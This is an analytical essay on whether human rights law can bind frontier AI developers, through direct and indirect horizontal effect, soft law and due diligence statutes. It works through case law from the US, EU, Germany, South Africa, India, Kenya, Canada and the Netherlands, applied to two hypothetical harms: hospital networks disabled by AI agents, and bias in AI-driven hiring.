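# Binding frontier AI developers to human rights duties: horizontal effect and mandatory due diligence

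## Why human rights law mostly binds states, and where AI developers stand

Human rights law is made up of the treaties, constitutional provisions and court decisions that protect people's basic interests, such as life, health, privacy and equal treatment. Most of it consists of promises by governments. A state that joins the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (the Covenant), one of the main United Nations human rights treaties, agrees to respect the rights in it and to ensure them to everyone within its territory and jurisdiction. Companies cannot join the Covenant and have no direct duties under it.

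Human rights law mostly binds states, but frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, are private. Hospitals, employers and government offices use these models, and a serious failure could injure people who have never dealt with the developer. Courts, international bodies and legislatures have each found ways to extend rights duties to private firms, but these differ considerably in whom they bind and how strictly.

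### Why the duties fall on states

The idea of a right does not imply that only governments must respect it. John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher of natural rights, held that no one, including private people, ought to harm another in life, health, liberty or possessions. *How to Tame the ‘Digital’ Shrew* (Pajuste, 2025) describes how a narrower view took over. As states gained power over their citizens, constitutional protection came to focus on restraining the state, and theorists developed the principle that rights apply only vertically, between the state and the individual. In the 1990s, after the fall of the Berlin Wall and the end of apartheid, the drafters of new constitutions reopened the question of whether rights also bind private parties, and the growth of transnational corporations and digital platforms has kept it open.

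Defenders of the vertical view rely mainly on personal autonomy. They argue that private people should be free to decide whom they deal with and on what terms, without having to justify themselves as a government must. Some add that markets work better that way. Critics reply, as Pajuste reports, that contract, property and injury law already regulate private choices, so applying constitutional rights to those choices would not impose legal limits where none existed. The autonomy argument is also much more persuasive for a family or a small club than for a company whose software screens job applicants for thousands of employers.

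*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) describes a parallel dispute among philosophers. On the institutionalist view, states bear human rights duties first, and others take them on when states fail. On the interactionist view, the duties apply directly to everyone, potentially including people who develop new technologies. Even on that view, positive rights (claims to receive something, such as medical care) create only imperfect duties, which leave latitude over how and when to help. A duty not to injure people leaves far less latitude, so an interactionist could hold a developer to it quite strictly.

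International law has so far stayed close to the institutionalist view. The standard statement is *General comment No. 31* (2004) by the UN Human Rights Committee, the group of experts that monitors the Covenant. The Committee's general comments are influential interpretations but do not bind states. It wrote that the Covenant's obligations bind states and have no "direct horizontal effect" in international law, meaning that one private party cannot hold another to them. It also warned against treating the Covenant as a substitute for domestic criminal or civil law. There are exceptions elsewhere in international law. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) gives the example of the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, which places obligations on individuals. For AI companies, however, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden conclude in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that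 international human rights law creates no legal obligation for private actors to take precautions against AI as a threat to human existence, although they see some movement towards recognising such obligations.

National constitutions often produce the same divide. While president, Donald Trump blocked several critics from his Twitter account, and a US appeals court held that this violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. (The Supreme Court later set the ruling aside as moot after Trump left office.) Pajuste points out that if Twitter itself had removed the same people's comments, they would have had no First Amendment claim, because Twitter is a private company.

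### A hypothetical developer and two kinds of harm

A hypothetical US frontier developer illustrates what this means for AI. It has 6,000 staff, €50 billion in assets and €30 billion in worldwide turnover, €4 billion of it in the EU. It hosts its model on computers it controls and sells access to customers. Its size matters because many statutes apply only above a certain number of staff or amount of revenue. Because it runs the model itself, it can, at least in principle, monitor how customers use the model and cut them off.

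In case A, agents (programs that use the model to carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) disable hospital networks in several countries. Thousands of people die, and losses reach €500 billion. This is catastrophic harm, meaning a single event or chain of events that causes mass death or losses far beyond what the company responsible could pay. Even if the developer had no debts and sold everything it owned, it could cover only a tenth of the losses.

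In case B, thousands of employers use the model for hiring, and it rejects applicants from one ethnic group slightly more often than others. This is systemic harm, which is spread across a population or institution and is often too slight in any one case for the victim to prove.

A hypothetical example shows why proof is so hard in case B. Suppose the model rejects 50 of every 100 applicants from other groups, and 52 of every 100 equally qualified applicants from the disfavoured group. If a million people from the disfavoured group apply, 20,000 of them lose a chance at a job because of the bias. But of every 52 rejected, 50 would have been rejected anyway. An applicant who knows only that they were rejected therefore has a one in 26 chance of having been harmed by the bias, while civil courts ordinarily require proof that the defendant's fault more probably than not caused the loss. Discrimination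 statutes in many countries ease this problem by accepting statistics about whole groups as evidence. However, someone has to collect those statistics, and each employer sees only its own applicants. The developer is best placed to see the pattern because it hosts the model.

Case A mainly engages the rights to life and health. The right to life is in article 6 of the Covenant, while the right to health is in a separate treaty monitored by the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. That committee's *General Comment No. 24* responds to cases in which states failed to hold companies to human rights standards and corporate activities then damaged economic, social and cultural rights. Case B engages non-discrimination, and also privacy if the model uses applicants' personal information. Under the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 31*, states must protect privacy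 by law and protect people from discrimination in areas of ordinary life such as work and housing.

### What the victims could claim as the law stands

The Covenant covers harm by private parties, but it places the duty on the state. According to the Committee, a state can itself violate the Covenant by permitting such harm, or by failing to take appropriate measures or exercise due diligence to prevent, punish, investigate or redress it. The company's conduct then matters as part of the case against the state.

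The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* sets out how demanding this duty is for the right to life. States must take reasonable measures against reasonably foreseeable threats from private persons and entities, provided the measures do not burden the state disproportionately. This is an obligation of means, so the state does not have to guarantee the outcome, and a death at private hands does not by itself put it in breach. The Committee noted that a state may also be in breach even though nobody has died, because compliance depends on how it handled the threat. The same logic applies when a statute places an obligation of means on a company. If the hypothetical developer had taken every reasonable measure and case A had happened anyway, it would have met its obligation.

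The Committee also expects states to ensure that companies based in their territory act consistently with the right to life where the companies' activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on people abroad. On that reading, the United States has a duty to a patient in a German hospital in case A. But the US government has long held that the Covenant does not protect people outside US territory. It also ratified the Covenant on the understanding that its articles would not be directly enforceable in US courts, and it has never ratified the treaty that contains the right to health.

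For some decades, foreign victims had another way into US courts through the Alien Tort Statute of 1789. It gives federal courts jurisdiction over civil claims by foreigners for wrongs that violate international law. After a 1980 ruling allowed a torture claim under the statute, victims of various abuses began to rely on it, including against companies. In 2004 the Supreme Court left a narrow opening for new kinds of claim, which it closed in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). The plaintiffs said that China's government had persecuted them for their religious beliefs, and that Cisco had developed the surveillance technology that allowed the authorities to find them. The Court held that the statute gives judges no power to create new rights to sue over breaches of international law. It also held that a separate US law on torture does not cover those who only aid and abet torture.

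Commentators with quite different perspectives on such lawsuits agree about the ruling's effect. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (2026) says the ruling removes a significant litigation risk for multinational companies. In *Supreme Court Decimates Key Remedies for Tech Complicity in Human Rights Abuse*, Batt (2026), a fellow at the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, says it nearly eliminates a way of holding technology companies to account. The loss is probably smaller in case A, because a negligent release of software would have been hard to fit under the Alien Tort Statute even before the ruling, and the patients' families could still bring ordinary negligence claims. But those claims would rest on domestic injury law, not on a human right that binds the developer.

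### Four routes to a private company

Direct horizontal effect closes the gap most completely. "Horizontal" refers to relations between private parties. Under this doctrine, the right itself binds private parties, and a victim can sue them for breaching it. A rejected applicant in case B could argue in court that the developer had violated the constitutional right to equality, without needing an employment statute or a contract. In Ireland, for example, courts have accepted since 1965 that constitutional rights may impose obligations on private parties.

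With indirect horizontal effect, the victim sues under ordinary private law, and the court uses rights to interpret that law. A family in case A would bring a negligence claim, and the judge might consider the right to life when deciding how much care the developer should have taken. Pajuste distinguishes a strong version from a weak one. In the strong version, all private law is subject to constitutional rights, so the family could challenge a rule that blocked its claim, such as one that let developers escape liability through their terms of service. In the weak version, the rule remains in force, and the judge only considers constitutional values when interpreting or developing it. Which version applies could decide a case in which existing negligence law plainly favours the developer.

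International bodies have taken a gentler approach through soft law, meaning agreed standards that are not themselves legally enforceable. The best known are the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which call on companies to respect human rights throughout their operations. Druzin and colleagues object that this leaves companies legally free to decide how much of the standard to adopt. Soft law can still matter, since judges and legislators borrow from it.

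Legislatures have done some of that borrowing in due diligence statutes. Human rights due diligence is a continuing process in which a company identifies, prevents, tracks and reports the harm it causes or could cause to people. France made a version of it compulsory for large companies in 2017. The EU followed in 2024 with its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which it narrowed in 2026.

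### Duties before the harm, liability after it

A regulator can enforce a duty to prevent harm before anyone has been harmed, whereas liability arises afterwards, when a court decides who must pay. A single law may contain both.

California has a preventive duty specifically for AI companies. Its Senate Bill 53, which the document archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, whether or not an incident occurs. The statute's threshold for catastrophe is far below case A. It covers certain foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

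Liability is weak in case A because the developer can lose at most €50 billion, even if the disaster costs ten times as much. Harm beyond that amount adds nothing to the threat of a lawsuit, and most victims would go uncompensated even if they won. In case B the developer could probably afford to pay, but victims may never learn that they have a claim. A duty to test the model for bias and report the results would help them more than a right to sue over a pattern nobody has measured.

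### Five questions for any regime

A regime for holding developers to account has to specify who is bound, what they must do, who checks compliance, who can sue, and what the penalties are for a breach. Leaving any of these vague can make the others ineffective. For example, a strict duty achieves little if nobody checks compliance, and people with a broad right to sue gain little from it if developers only have to publish a document.

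The answers to these questions show that the Covenant alone does little to constrain the hypothetical developer. The Covenant binds the state, which must take reasonable measures against foreseeable private threats. The Human Rights Committee checks compliance by examining the reports that states submit. Individuals can complain to the Committee only about states that have accepted its complaints procedure, which the United States has not, and they cannot complain about companies. A state that violates the Covenant owes its victims reparation, but the developer owes them nothing under the Covenant in either case A or case B.

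## Courts that apply rights directly against companies

Unlike the Covenant, some national constitutions place duties on private parties. To use one against a company, a claimant must show that a legal text binds private parties, that it does so for the right in question, that the company breached that right, and that the court can order a worthwhile remedy. Much of the case law concerns the first two points, because very few constitutions list the rights that a company owes to people it has no contract with.

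### South Africa and India

South Africa's 1996 constitution has some of the most developed provisions on applying rights to private parties. Under section 8(2), a right binds people and companies where courts find it applicable, given the nature of the right and of the duty it would impose. Courts do not have to make that assessment for discrimination, because section 9(4) forbids any person, including a company, to discriminate unfairly.

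The Constitutional Court applied section 8(2) in *Governing Body of the Juma Musjid Primary School v. Essay* (2011). A private trust owned land in Durban on which the provincial government ran a public school. The trust and the province could not agree on terms, and the trust obtained an eviction order. The Constitutional Court held that the trust had no duty to provide schooling, which was the province's job, but did have a duty not to impair the pupils' right to a basic education. It set the eviction order aside while the province looked for places for the pupils elsewhere, and allowed the eviction once the province had found them, so the trust's duty delayed the eviction but did not prevent it.

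On this reading, section 8(2) mainly stops private parties from interfering with rights that people already have. That would support a claim that a developer's model had shut down a hospital. It would give less support to a claim that the developer should have tested the model for bias or monitored how customers used it, since both require positive action. The court later went a little further in *Daniels v. Scribante* (2017), when it allowed a woman living on a farm to make basic improvements to her home, such as an indoor water supply and a ceiling, without the owner's consent. The court rejected the idea that private parties can never have positive duties, although the woman was willing to pay for the work herself.

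South African courts can grant any appropriate relief, but section 8(3) of the constitution requires them to apply rights against private parties through ordinary law. If legislation already gives effect to the right, the claimant normally has to use that legislation. If it does not, the court applies the common law and develops it where necessary, which ensures that some remedy exists. A claim based on the right to life would therefore probably become a claim in delict, South Africa's law of civil wrongs. The claimant would normally have to prove fault and causation, so a remedy would not be easy to obtain.

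India's Supreme Court has also applied constitutional rights to private parties, with much less support from the constitution's text. A few articles clearly cover private conduct, such as those banning untouchability, forced labour and the employment of children in factories, but most of the others appeared to bind only the state. In *Kaushal Kishor v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (2023), which arose after a state minister described a gang rape as a political conspiracy, four of the five judges held that people can enforce their rights to free speech (article 19) and to life and personal liberty (article 21) against parties other than the state. Justice Nagarathna dissented on this point and would have left victims of private wrongs to rely mostly on ordinary law.

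The holding could matter a lot, because Indian courts have long read rights to health and privacy into article 21. But the majority gave no test for which private parties owe which duties, and no company was a party to the case. A victim in case A could cite *Kaushal Kishor* against the hypothetical developer, but the developer could reasonably reply that the judgment settles almost nothing about the claim.

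### The EU Charter: from Mangold to Bauer

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has no counterpart to section 8(2). Article 51 addresses the Charter to EU institutions, and to member states when they implement EU law. It does not mention private parties, and many lawyers concluded that the Charter could not bind them. Frantziou, in *The Horizontal Effect of the Charter*, finds this argument weak because the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) had rejected a very similar one in 1976. In *Defrenne*, the court held that a treaty article on equal pay bound private employers even though the article was formally addressed to states.

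The modern line of cases begins with *Mangold* (2005), decided before the Charter became binding. A German lawyer had hired a 56-year-old man on a fixed-term contract under a statute that let employers use such contracts freely for older workers. An EU directive prohibited age discrimination, but directives bind states, not private parties, and Germany still had time left to implement this one. The CJEU avoided both problems by holding that the ban on age discrimination was a general principle of EU law. The German court therefore had to set aside any conflicting national rule, even in a dispute between private parties.

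After the Charter became binding in December 2009, the CJEU gradually began to base its reasoning on the Charter's own articles. Vera Egenberger, who belonged to no church, applied to a German Protestant welfare organisation for a job writing a report on racial discrimination. The advertisement required church membership, and she did not get an interview. In *Egenberger* (2018), the court held that the ban on religious discrimination in article 21 was "sufficient in itself" to give people a right they could rely on against a private party in a field covered by EU law. It held the same of article 47, the right to an effective judicial remedy. A German court would have to disapply national law that it could not reconcile with these rights.

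In *Bauer* (2018), the CJEU extended the approach to a social right. Two widows asked their late husbands' employers, one of them private, to pay for annual leave the men had not taken. Under German law, the claim ended when the worker died. The CJEU held that the right to paid annual leave in article 31(2) was mandatory and unconditional, so the private employer could not rely on the German rule. It added that article 51 did not exclude private parties merely because it did not mention them.

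Four years earlier, the court had refused to give the same effect to article 27, which covers workers' right to information and consultation. In *Association de médiation sociale* (*AMS*, 2014), a French association argued that it was too small to need a union representative, because French law left workers on subsidised contracts out of the headcount. The CJEU agreed with the union that this exclusion breached an EU directive. But article 27 guarantees information and consultation only in the cases and under the conditions that EU and national law provide. It doesn't specify which workers an employer has to count, so it needed further legislation to take full effect. The ban on age discrimination didn't, because it is already clear what the ban forbids an employer to do. The union could only seek damages from the French state.

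According to Frantziou, by May 2020 the CJEU had recognised direct horizontal effect for at least three articles (21, 31 and 47) and ruled it out for three others (26, on people with disabilities; 27, on workplace consultation; and 38, on consumer protection). It had not decided on most of the rest. The reasoning in *AMS* gives some indication of how a court would treat the rights in case A. Article 35, on health care, provides for medical treatment under conditions set by national laws and practices, which looks very much like article 27. Article 2, the right to life, has no such qualification. A court would still have to find that the dispute fell within a field covered by EU law.

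The Charter had a fairly narrow effect in these cases. Each claimant already had some basis for a claim in employment law, and EU law removed the national rule that blocked it. None of the judgments created a general action for damages against companies that violate the Charter. Frantziou argues that the court's reliance on the older idea of direct effect causes conceptual, procedural and remedial problems, and that the court should treat the application of rights between private parties as a separate constitutional principle.

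### Meta in the Kenyan courts

The closest precedent for systemic harm by a technology company comes from Kenya, whose 2010 constitution makes the Bill of Rights binding on all persons and defines "person" to include companies. The case concerns Facebook posts during the 2020–2022 war in Ethiopia's Tigray region. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) describes the killing at the centre of the case. A viral post identified Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor, as Tigrayan and alleged he had links with the Tigray People's Liberation Front. Three weeks after the first such post, a group of men followed him home from his university and shot him.

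His son, Abrham Meareg, brought a petition against Meta, Facebook's owner, in December 2022. Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty International legal adviser, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation, joined him. Tekle says that false posts about him have made it unsafe for him to return to Ethiopia. The petitioners allege that Meta failed to take down dangerous posts and that its algorithm recommended such material to users. They also allege that Meta discriminated by protecting users in some other countries better than users in Africa. The petition relies on rights including life, dignity, privacy and equality.

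The claimants want orders that would change how Facebook works. *The case Meta has fought tooth and nail to stop*, by Foxglove, the British group supporting the claim, lists orders to stop promoting viral hate, to demote incitement to violence and to employ enough moderators in the relevant languages. The claimants also want compensation for other victims. The two funds they are seeking total £1.8 billion, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ, 2025).

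Meta asked the court to strike out the petition. It argued that it was a Delaware company with no employees in Kenya, that the events had happened in Ethiopia, and that the Kenyan constitution did not apply abroad. It also said the dispute was contractual, because users accept terms of service that send disputes to California courts. The petitioners replied that moderators in Nairobi, working for a contractor, had handled content from Ethiopia at the time.

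In *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025), the High Court of Kenya refused to strike out a petition against Meta. Justice Mugambi noted that the parties disagreed about the facts behind Meta's objections, and held that the court had jurisdiction to consider whether decisions by moderators in Kenya had affected human rights outside the country. He also certified the case for a bench of at least three judges because it raised substantial questions of law, including how far social media platforms should answer for human rights violations that result from their use of AI, and whether Meta's systems intentionally treat regions of the world differently.

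The court has not decided whether Meta owed the professor a duty, whether it breached one, or whether Facebook's recommendations contributed to his death. Gathimba reports that the High Court had scheduled a hearing for 12 November 2026 on the petitioners' request to add new evidence, which Meta opposes. The hearing date was nearly four years after they filed the petition.

A Kenyan court might accept a similar case against the hypothetical developer. The moderation centre gave the petitioners a connection to Kenya that a company selling access to a model over the internet might not have, but a weaker connection may be enough. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* describes an earlier claim by a former moderator, in which Kenya's employment court took into account that Meta offered its products to Kenyans and earned advertising revenue in Kenya. Nothias argues that a technology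 company without a registered local office can be fully present in a country and yet "strategically absent" when someone sues it.

### The state action doctrine in the United States

Most frontier developers are American, and US constitutional law makes it much harder to win rights claims against companies. Under the state action doctrine, constitutional claims against a private party such as Twitter fail unless a court can treat its conduct as the government's own. The main exception is the Thirteenth Amendment, which bans slavery by private parties as well as by governments.

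*Marsh v. Alabama* (1946) is the most favourable decision for claimants. A shipbuilding company owned the whole town of Chickasaw, including its streets and pavements. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, handed out religious literature there without the company's permission, and the state convicted her of trespass. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction. It reasoned that the town worked like any other, and that the more an owner opens property to the public, the more its users' rights limit the owner's.

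Later courts have confined *Marsh* to something close to its facts, although its reasoning would seem to suit a large digital platform or an AI model on which much of the public depends. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), two producers said that a private nonprofit had suspended them from New York's public-access television channels because of a film critical of it. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the nonprofit was a private actor, even though the city had chosen it to run the channels and state rules required it to accept programmes on a first-come, first-served basis.

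The majority explained that performing a public function makes a private body a state actor only if government has traditionally and exclusively performed that function. Holding elections and running a company town meet this test, but hosting other people's speech does not, and neither does supplying electricity, however much people depend on it. A private body can also become a state actor if the government compels it to take a particular action or acts jointly with it.

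Governments have never had a monopoly on answering questions or screening job applicants, so the hypothetical developer would almost certainly count as private in cases A and B. But if a public agency used the model to refuse welfare benefits, the agency would have to respect claimants' constitutional rights, and the developer might share that duty if it had worked closely enough with the agency on the decisions. Applicants for private jobs have to rely on employment statutes, which may reach suppliers as well as employers. In 2024, a federal judge in California allowed a discrimination claim to proceed against Workday, a supplier of hiring software, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent.

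### Suing companies under international law

Some claimants have sued companies for violating international law rather than a constitution. Until June 2026, the main way to do this was through the US Alien Tort Statute. In 2004 the Supreme Court limited new kinds of claims to those where the international rule was definite and widely accepted, and where it was prudent for a court to allow the suit without instructions from Congress. Three later cases narrowed the claims that companies could face.

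- In *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum* (2013), Nigerians accused oil companies of helping their government to commit abuses in the Niger Delta. The Court held that the statute does not cover violations that take place outside the United States.
- *Jesner v. Arab Bank* (2018) concerned a Jordanian bank that victims of terrorism accused of handling money for the attackers. The Court ruled out claims against foreign corporations.
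- In *Nestlé USA v. Doe* (2021), people from Mali said that traffickers had taken them as children to work on cocoa farms in Ivory Coast, and sued two US companies that bought from such farms. The Court held that general corporate activity in the United States, such as making business decisions there, was not enough of a domestic connection.

A claim against an American developer that trained and ran its model in the United States might have survived all three rulings, because the developer would not have been a foreign corporation and its engineers' work on the model would have been more specific than general corporate oversight. The US Supreme Court removed that possibility in its 2026 *Cisco* judgment, when it refused to create any new claims under the statute. It reasoned that such cases by their nature affect foreign policy and that, under the US constitution, Congress must decide who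 can sue. Justice Sotomayor, in a dissent that two colleagues joined on this point, wrote that the majority had overruled the 2004 decision without admitting it.

The majority left open claims for piracy, violation of safe conducts and offences against ambassadors, which lawyers of the 1780s would have recognised. It also acknowledged in a footnote that few claimants had won a final judgment but many had obtained large settlements. The ruling therefore removes more pressure on companies than the number of final judgments suggests. Congress could restore that pressure with a new statute.

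Canada's Supreme Court has left open whether companies can be sued directly for breaching customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding. In *Nevsun Resources Ltd. v. Araya* (2020), three Eritrean refugees said that Eritrea's military conscription system had forced them to work at a mine majority-owned by Nevsun, a British Columbia company. They sued Nevsun for breaches of customary international law, including its bans on slavery, forced labour and crimes against humanity. Customary law is automatically part of Canadian common law unless legislation conflicts with it. Five of the nine judges held that it was not "plain and obvious" that such a claim against a company would fail, and allowed the case to proceed.

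That is a low threshold. Four judges disagreed, and the parties settled later in 2020, so no trial court decided whether Nevsun was liable or how to calculate damages for a breach of international custom. The ruling also depends on rules that almost every state accepts, and there is no such rule about releasing software carelessly. Case B comes slightly closer, since international law prohibits systematic racial discrimination, but a small, unintended difference in rejection rates is far from the conduct courts have had in mind when applying that prohibition.

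### The company's own rights

A judge who applies rights directly to a company has to weigh one private party's rights against another's, because a company and its owners, unlike a government department, can answer a rights claim by invoking their own rights. South Africa's constitution gives companies rights where the nature of the right and of the company allows. The EU Charter protects property and the freedom to conduct a business. A US developer would probably also argue that the First Amendment protects some of its choices about what its model produces.

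The sequel to *Egenberger* illustrates the problem. Germany's Federal Labour Court awarded Egenberger compensation in 2018. In 2025, some 13 years after she applied for the job, the Federal Constitutional Court overturned the award and sent the case back for another decision. It held that the labour court had given too little weight to the church's constitutional right to run its own affairs.

Critics say that judges should not make these choices. Frantziou traces the complaint to Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, a German constitutional lawyer who attacked his country's *Lüth* judgment of 1958, in which the court had used rights to interpret private law. He argued that once rights enter private disputes, judges have to rank values such as liberty and equality without reliable criteria, and end up making law. *Mangold* provoked a similar reaction. In 2008 Roman Herzog, a former German president,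 co-wrote an article titled "Stop the European Court of Justice".

Applying rights directly can also be unfair to the defendant. The lawyer in *Mangold* had relied on a German statute, and the private employer in *Bauer* had done what German law told him. Neither could easily have known that an EU principle would override German law. Courts can reduce this unfairness, as the CJEU did in *Defrenne* when it limited workers' claims to back pay for periods before its judgment. But a frontier developer deciding whether to release a model would still have little idea what a phrase like "the right to life" required of it, such as how many tests to run or which customers to turn away.

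The reply is that people need constitutional rights against governments because governments can do them serious harm and are hard to escape, and the same is now true of some companies. An applicant in case B cannot avoid the developer, because the employer chose the model and the applicant may not know it exists. The patients in case A never agreed to anything. A company's autonomy also differs from a person's, because the law lets shareholders keep profits while limiting their losses to what they invested. In case A, the victims would bear most of the losses. It is hard to see why respect for the owners' freedom should rule out a duty to avoid imposing such losses on strangers.

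This is a persuasive argument for giving powerful companies duties, but a much weaker one for having judges define them. Legislatures can set size thresholds, specify what testing a company must do and give it time to comply. South African courts turn first to legislation and fall back on the constitution when there is none, which accommodates both sides of the argument.

### Cases A and B

In case A, the right to life would probably bind the developer in South Africa and Kenya, and possibly in India. The families would still have to prove that the developer's own conduct breached the right. The developer would argue that it had taken reasonable precautions and that the harm came from a customer who instructed the agents or an attacker who hijacked them. No court applying rights directly has yet decided how to divide responsibility between the maker of an AI model and the people who use it.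 In the EU, the families would also have to show that the dispute falls within a field that EU law covers.

The doctrine could be more useful before the disaster. Kenya's constitution allows claims over threatened as well as actual violations of rights, and lets organisations sue in the public interest. A Kenyan group could therefore ask for an order against the release of a dangerous model before anyone died. It would need evidence of the danger, which the developer would mostly hold, and an order that worked across borders. Meta has already argued that a Kenyan court cannot bring about changes to Facebook's algorithm. US courts often enforce foreign judgments for money but seldom foreign orders to act. The Kenyan court could threaten the developer's local business, but that might not matter much to a company with €30 billion in turnover. An EU court would have more leverage, because the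 developer earns €4 billion a year there.

Case B is a better fit, because courts and constitutions have applied the ban on discrimination to private parties more readily than any other right. Claimants also need the doctrine least for this right, since South Africa and the EU member states already have equality statutes that bind employers. Direct effect would matter if one of those statutes had a gap. For example, if a member state exempted suppliers of hiring software from discrimination claims, a rejected applicant could ask the court to disapply the exemption under article 21, as Egenberger did with German law on church employers. It is unsettled whether article 21 binds a supplier that makes no hiring decisions itself.

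The applicant would also need evidence. In *Meister* (2012), a woman who had twice been rejected for the same job suspected discrimination. The CJEU held that EU equality law gave her no right to find out whether the employer had hired someone else, or on what criteria, although a court could take into account the employer's refusal to disclose anything. An applicant in case B would face the same obstacle. The Kenyan petitioners could cite news reports of killings that families linked to particular Facebook posts, but journalists would be unlikely to detect a two-point difference in rejection rates by interviewing applicants.

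## Rights that shape negligence law and the state's duty to regulate

Most countries have no provision like Kenya's that makes constitutional rights binding on companies. Their courts can still give rights indirect horizontal effect, usually by using them to interpret an open standard in private law, such as "reasonable care" or "good faith". Legislators or earlier judges left these standards vague so that they could cover unforeseen situations.

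### From a film boycott to Facebook

The German Federal Constitutional Court established the doctrine in *Lüth* (1958). Erich Lüth, the head of Hamburg's press office, had called for a boycott of a new film by Veit Harlan, who had directed the antisemitic film *Jud Süß* under the Nazis. The new film's producer and distributor won an injunction against Lüth under a provision of the Civil Code on intentional harm "contrary to good morals". The Constitutional Court overturned the injunction. It held that constitutional rights express values that apply to the whole legal system, so civil courts must take them into account when they interpret open-ended phrases such as "good morals". It found that the lower court had given too little weight to Lüth's freedom to speak on a matter of public concern.

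In that case, a right shielded an individual from a private lawsuit. German courts later used the same method to limit what powerful private organisations may do. The 2018 stadium ban decision concerned a 16-year-old Bayern Munich supporter. After fans clashed at a 2006 match in Duisburg, the home club banned him from football stadiums across Germany for about two years, and the ban stayed in place after prosecutors dropped their investigation of him. Normally, the owner of a venue can turn people away without giving reasons. The Constitutional Court held that the right to equal treatment requires organisers to have an objective reason for excluding someone when an event is open to the general public and exclusion would seriously limit that person's participation in social life. The organiser must also normally let the person respond to the accusations. The supporter still lost, because the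 clash in Duisburg gave the club enough reason to fear further trouble.

The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, applied similar reasoning to Facebook in two judgments of July 2021. Facebook had deleted posts about migrants and suspended the users' accounts under its hate speech rules. German law invalidates standard contract terms that put the other party at an unreasonable disadvantage. The court decided what was unreasonable by weighing the users' rights to free expression and equal treatment against Facebook's own rights. *Fundamental Rights Obligations of Private Platform Operators* (Wischmeyer, 2023) sets out the resulting requirements. Facebook may prohibit some lawful posts, but it needs an objective reason based on verifiable facts, and it cannot simply ban certain political views. It must also make reasonable efforts to establish the facts, including by hearing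 the user. Facebook's terms did not guarantee a hearing, so the court held them invalid and ordered the company to restore the posts.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to consider users' rights under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights when they enforce their terms. Wischmeyer argues that German courts must therefore rely on the Charter instead of the German constitution, with nearly identical results. Lawyers do not all agree on which cases count as indirect effect. Wischmeyer includes *Egenberger*, whereas Frantziou treats it as direct effect.

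These cases protect people whom a company wants to exclude. A customer of the hypothetical developer could use them to demand a reason and a hearing before losing access to the model. Waiting for a hearing could be dangerous if the customer's agents were attacking a hospital, although the Federal Court of Justice allowed narrow exceptions to hearing users in advance. The patients have no contract with the developer for a court to interpret, so they would have to rely on negligence law, where the leading example is Dutch.

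### Milieudefensie v. Shell

In 2019, Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, and several other groups sued Shell under article 6:162 of the Dutch Civil Code. The article covers unlawful acts, including breaches of unwritten rules of proper social conduct. Dutch lawyers call these rules the social standard of care, which works much like reasonable care in English or American negligence law. The groups asked the court to order Shell to cut its emissions and did not seek damages.

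The claimants won at first instance, where the Hague District Court (2021) ordered Shell to cut the group's net carbon dioxide emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by the end of 2030. The order covered emissions from Shell's own operations, its suppliers, and the customers who burn its fuel. Shell had to guarantee the result for its own operations, but only had to make a serious effort (an obligation of means) for suppliers and customers. The court let Shell choose how to comply and, according to the legal news site JD Supra, set no penalty payments for failure.

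The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) overturned the order but kept much of the reasoning behind it. It started from the open standard, which Dutch courts try to define using objective sources, such as legislation, fundamental rights, case law and expert reports, rather than a judge's personal opinion.

The court then relied on articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protect life and private and family life. After reviewing judgments from countries including Pakistan, Colombia, Brazil and India, it concluded that protection from dangerous climate change is a human right. States have the main duty to provide that protection. But the court held that the values behind these rights also help determine what a company must do, depending on how serious the danger is, how much the company has contributed to it and how much it can do about it. On these grounds, the court expected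 more of Shell than of most companies.

Soft law supported the same conclusion. The UN Guiding Principles and the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies call on businesses to address harm linked to their products. Neither is binding, but Shell had endorsed both. In *The indirect horizontal effect of human rights*, Douvartzidis describes this as making soft law usable in court. The Court of Appeal held that Shell had a legal duty to limit its emissions, even where no statute required it to.

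The claim failed because the court could not say how large the cut should be. The court saw no threat of a breach over emissions from Shell's own operations and the energy it buys, which the claimants put at about 5% of its total, because Shell had set itself a target equivalent to a 48% cut from 2019 and was well on the way to meeting it. The remaining emissions came from customers burning Shell's fuel. Climate scientists broadly agree that global emissions must fall by a net 45% by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C, but that figure is an average across all countries and industries. If Shell sold gas to a factory that had previously burned another supplier's coal, Shell's emissions would rise while the world's might fall.

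The court also looked for a figure specific to oil and gas. Even after the claimants converted the experts' estimates to the same base year, the required cuts ranged from 28.5% to 51.7% for oil and from 30.1% to 50.5% for gas. The International Energy Agency had changed its projection for oil from 35% to 28% within two years. The judges were unwilling to turn any of these figures into a binding limit for one company.

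The precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty about serious harm is not a good reason to delay action, did not help the claimants either. The court replied that the uncertainty concerned the standard Shell had to meet, since nobody in the case disputed the effects of carbon dioxide. The principle did not allow a court to ignore that uncertainty to a private party's detriment.

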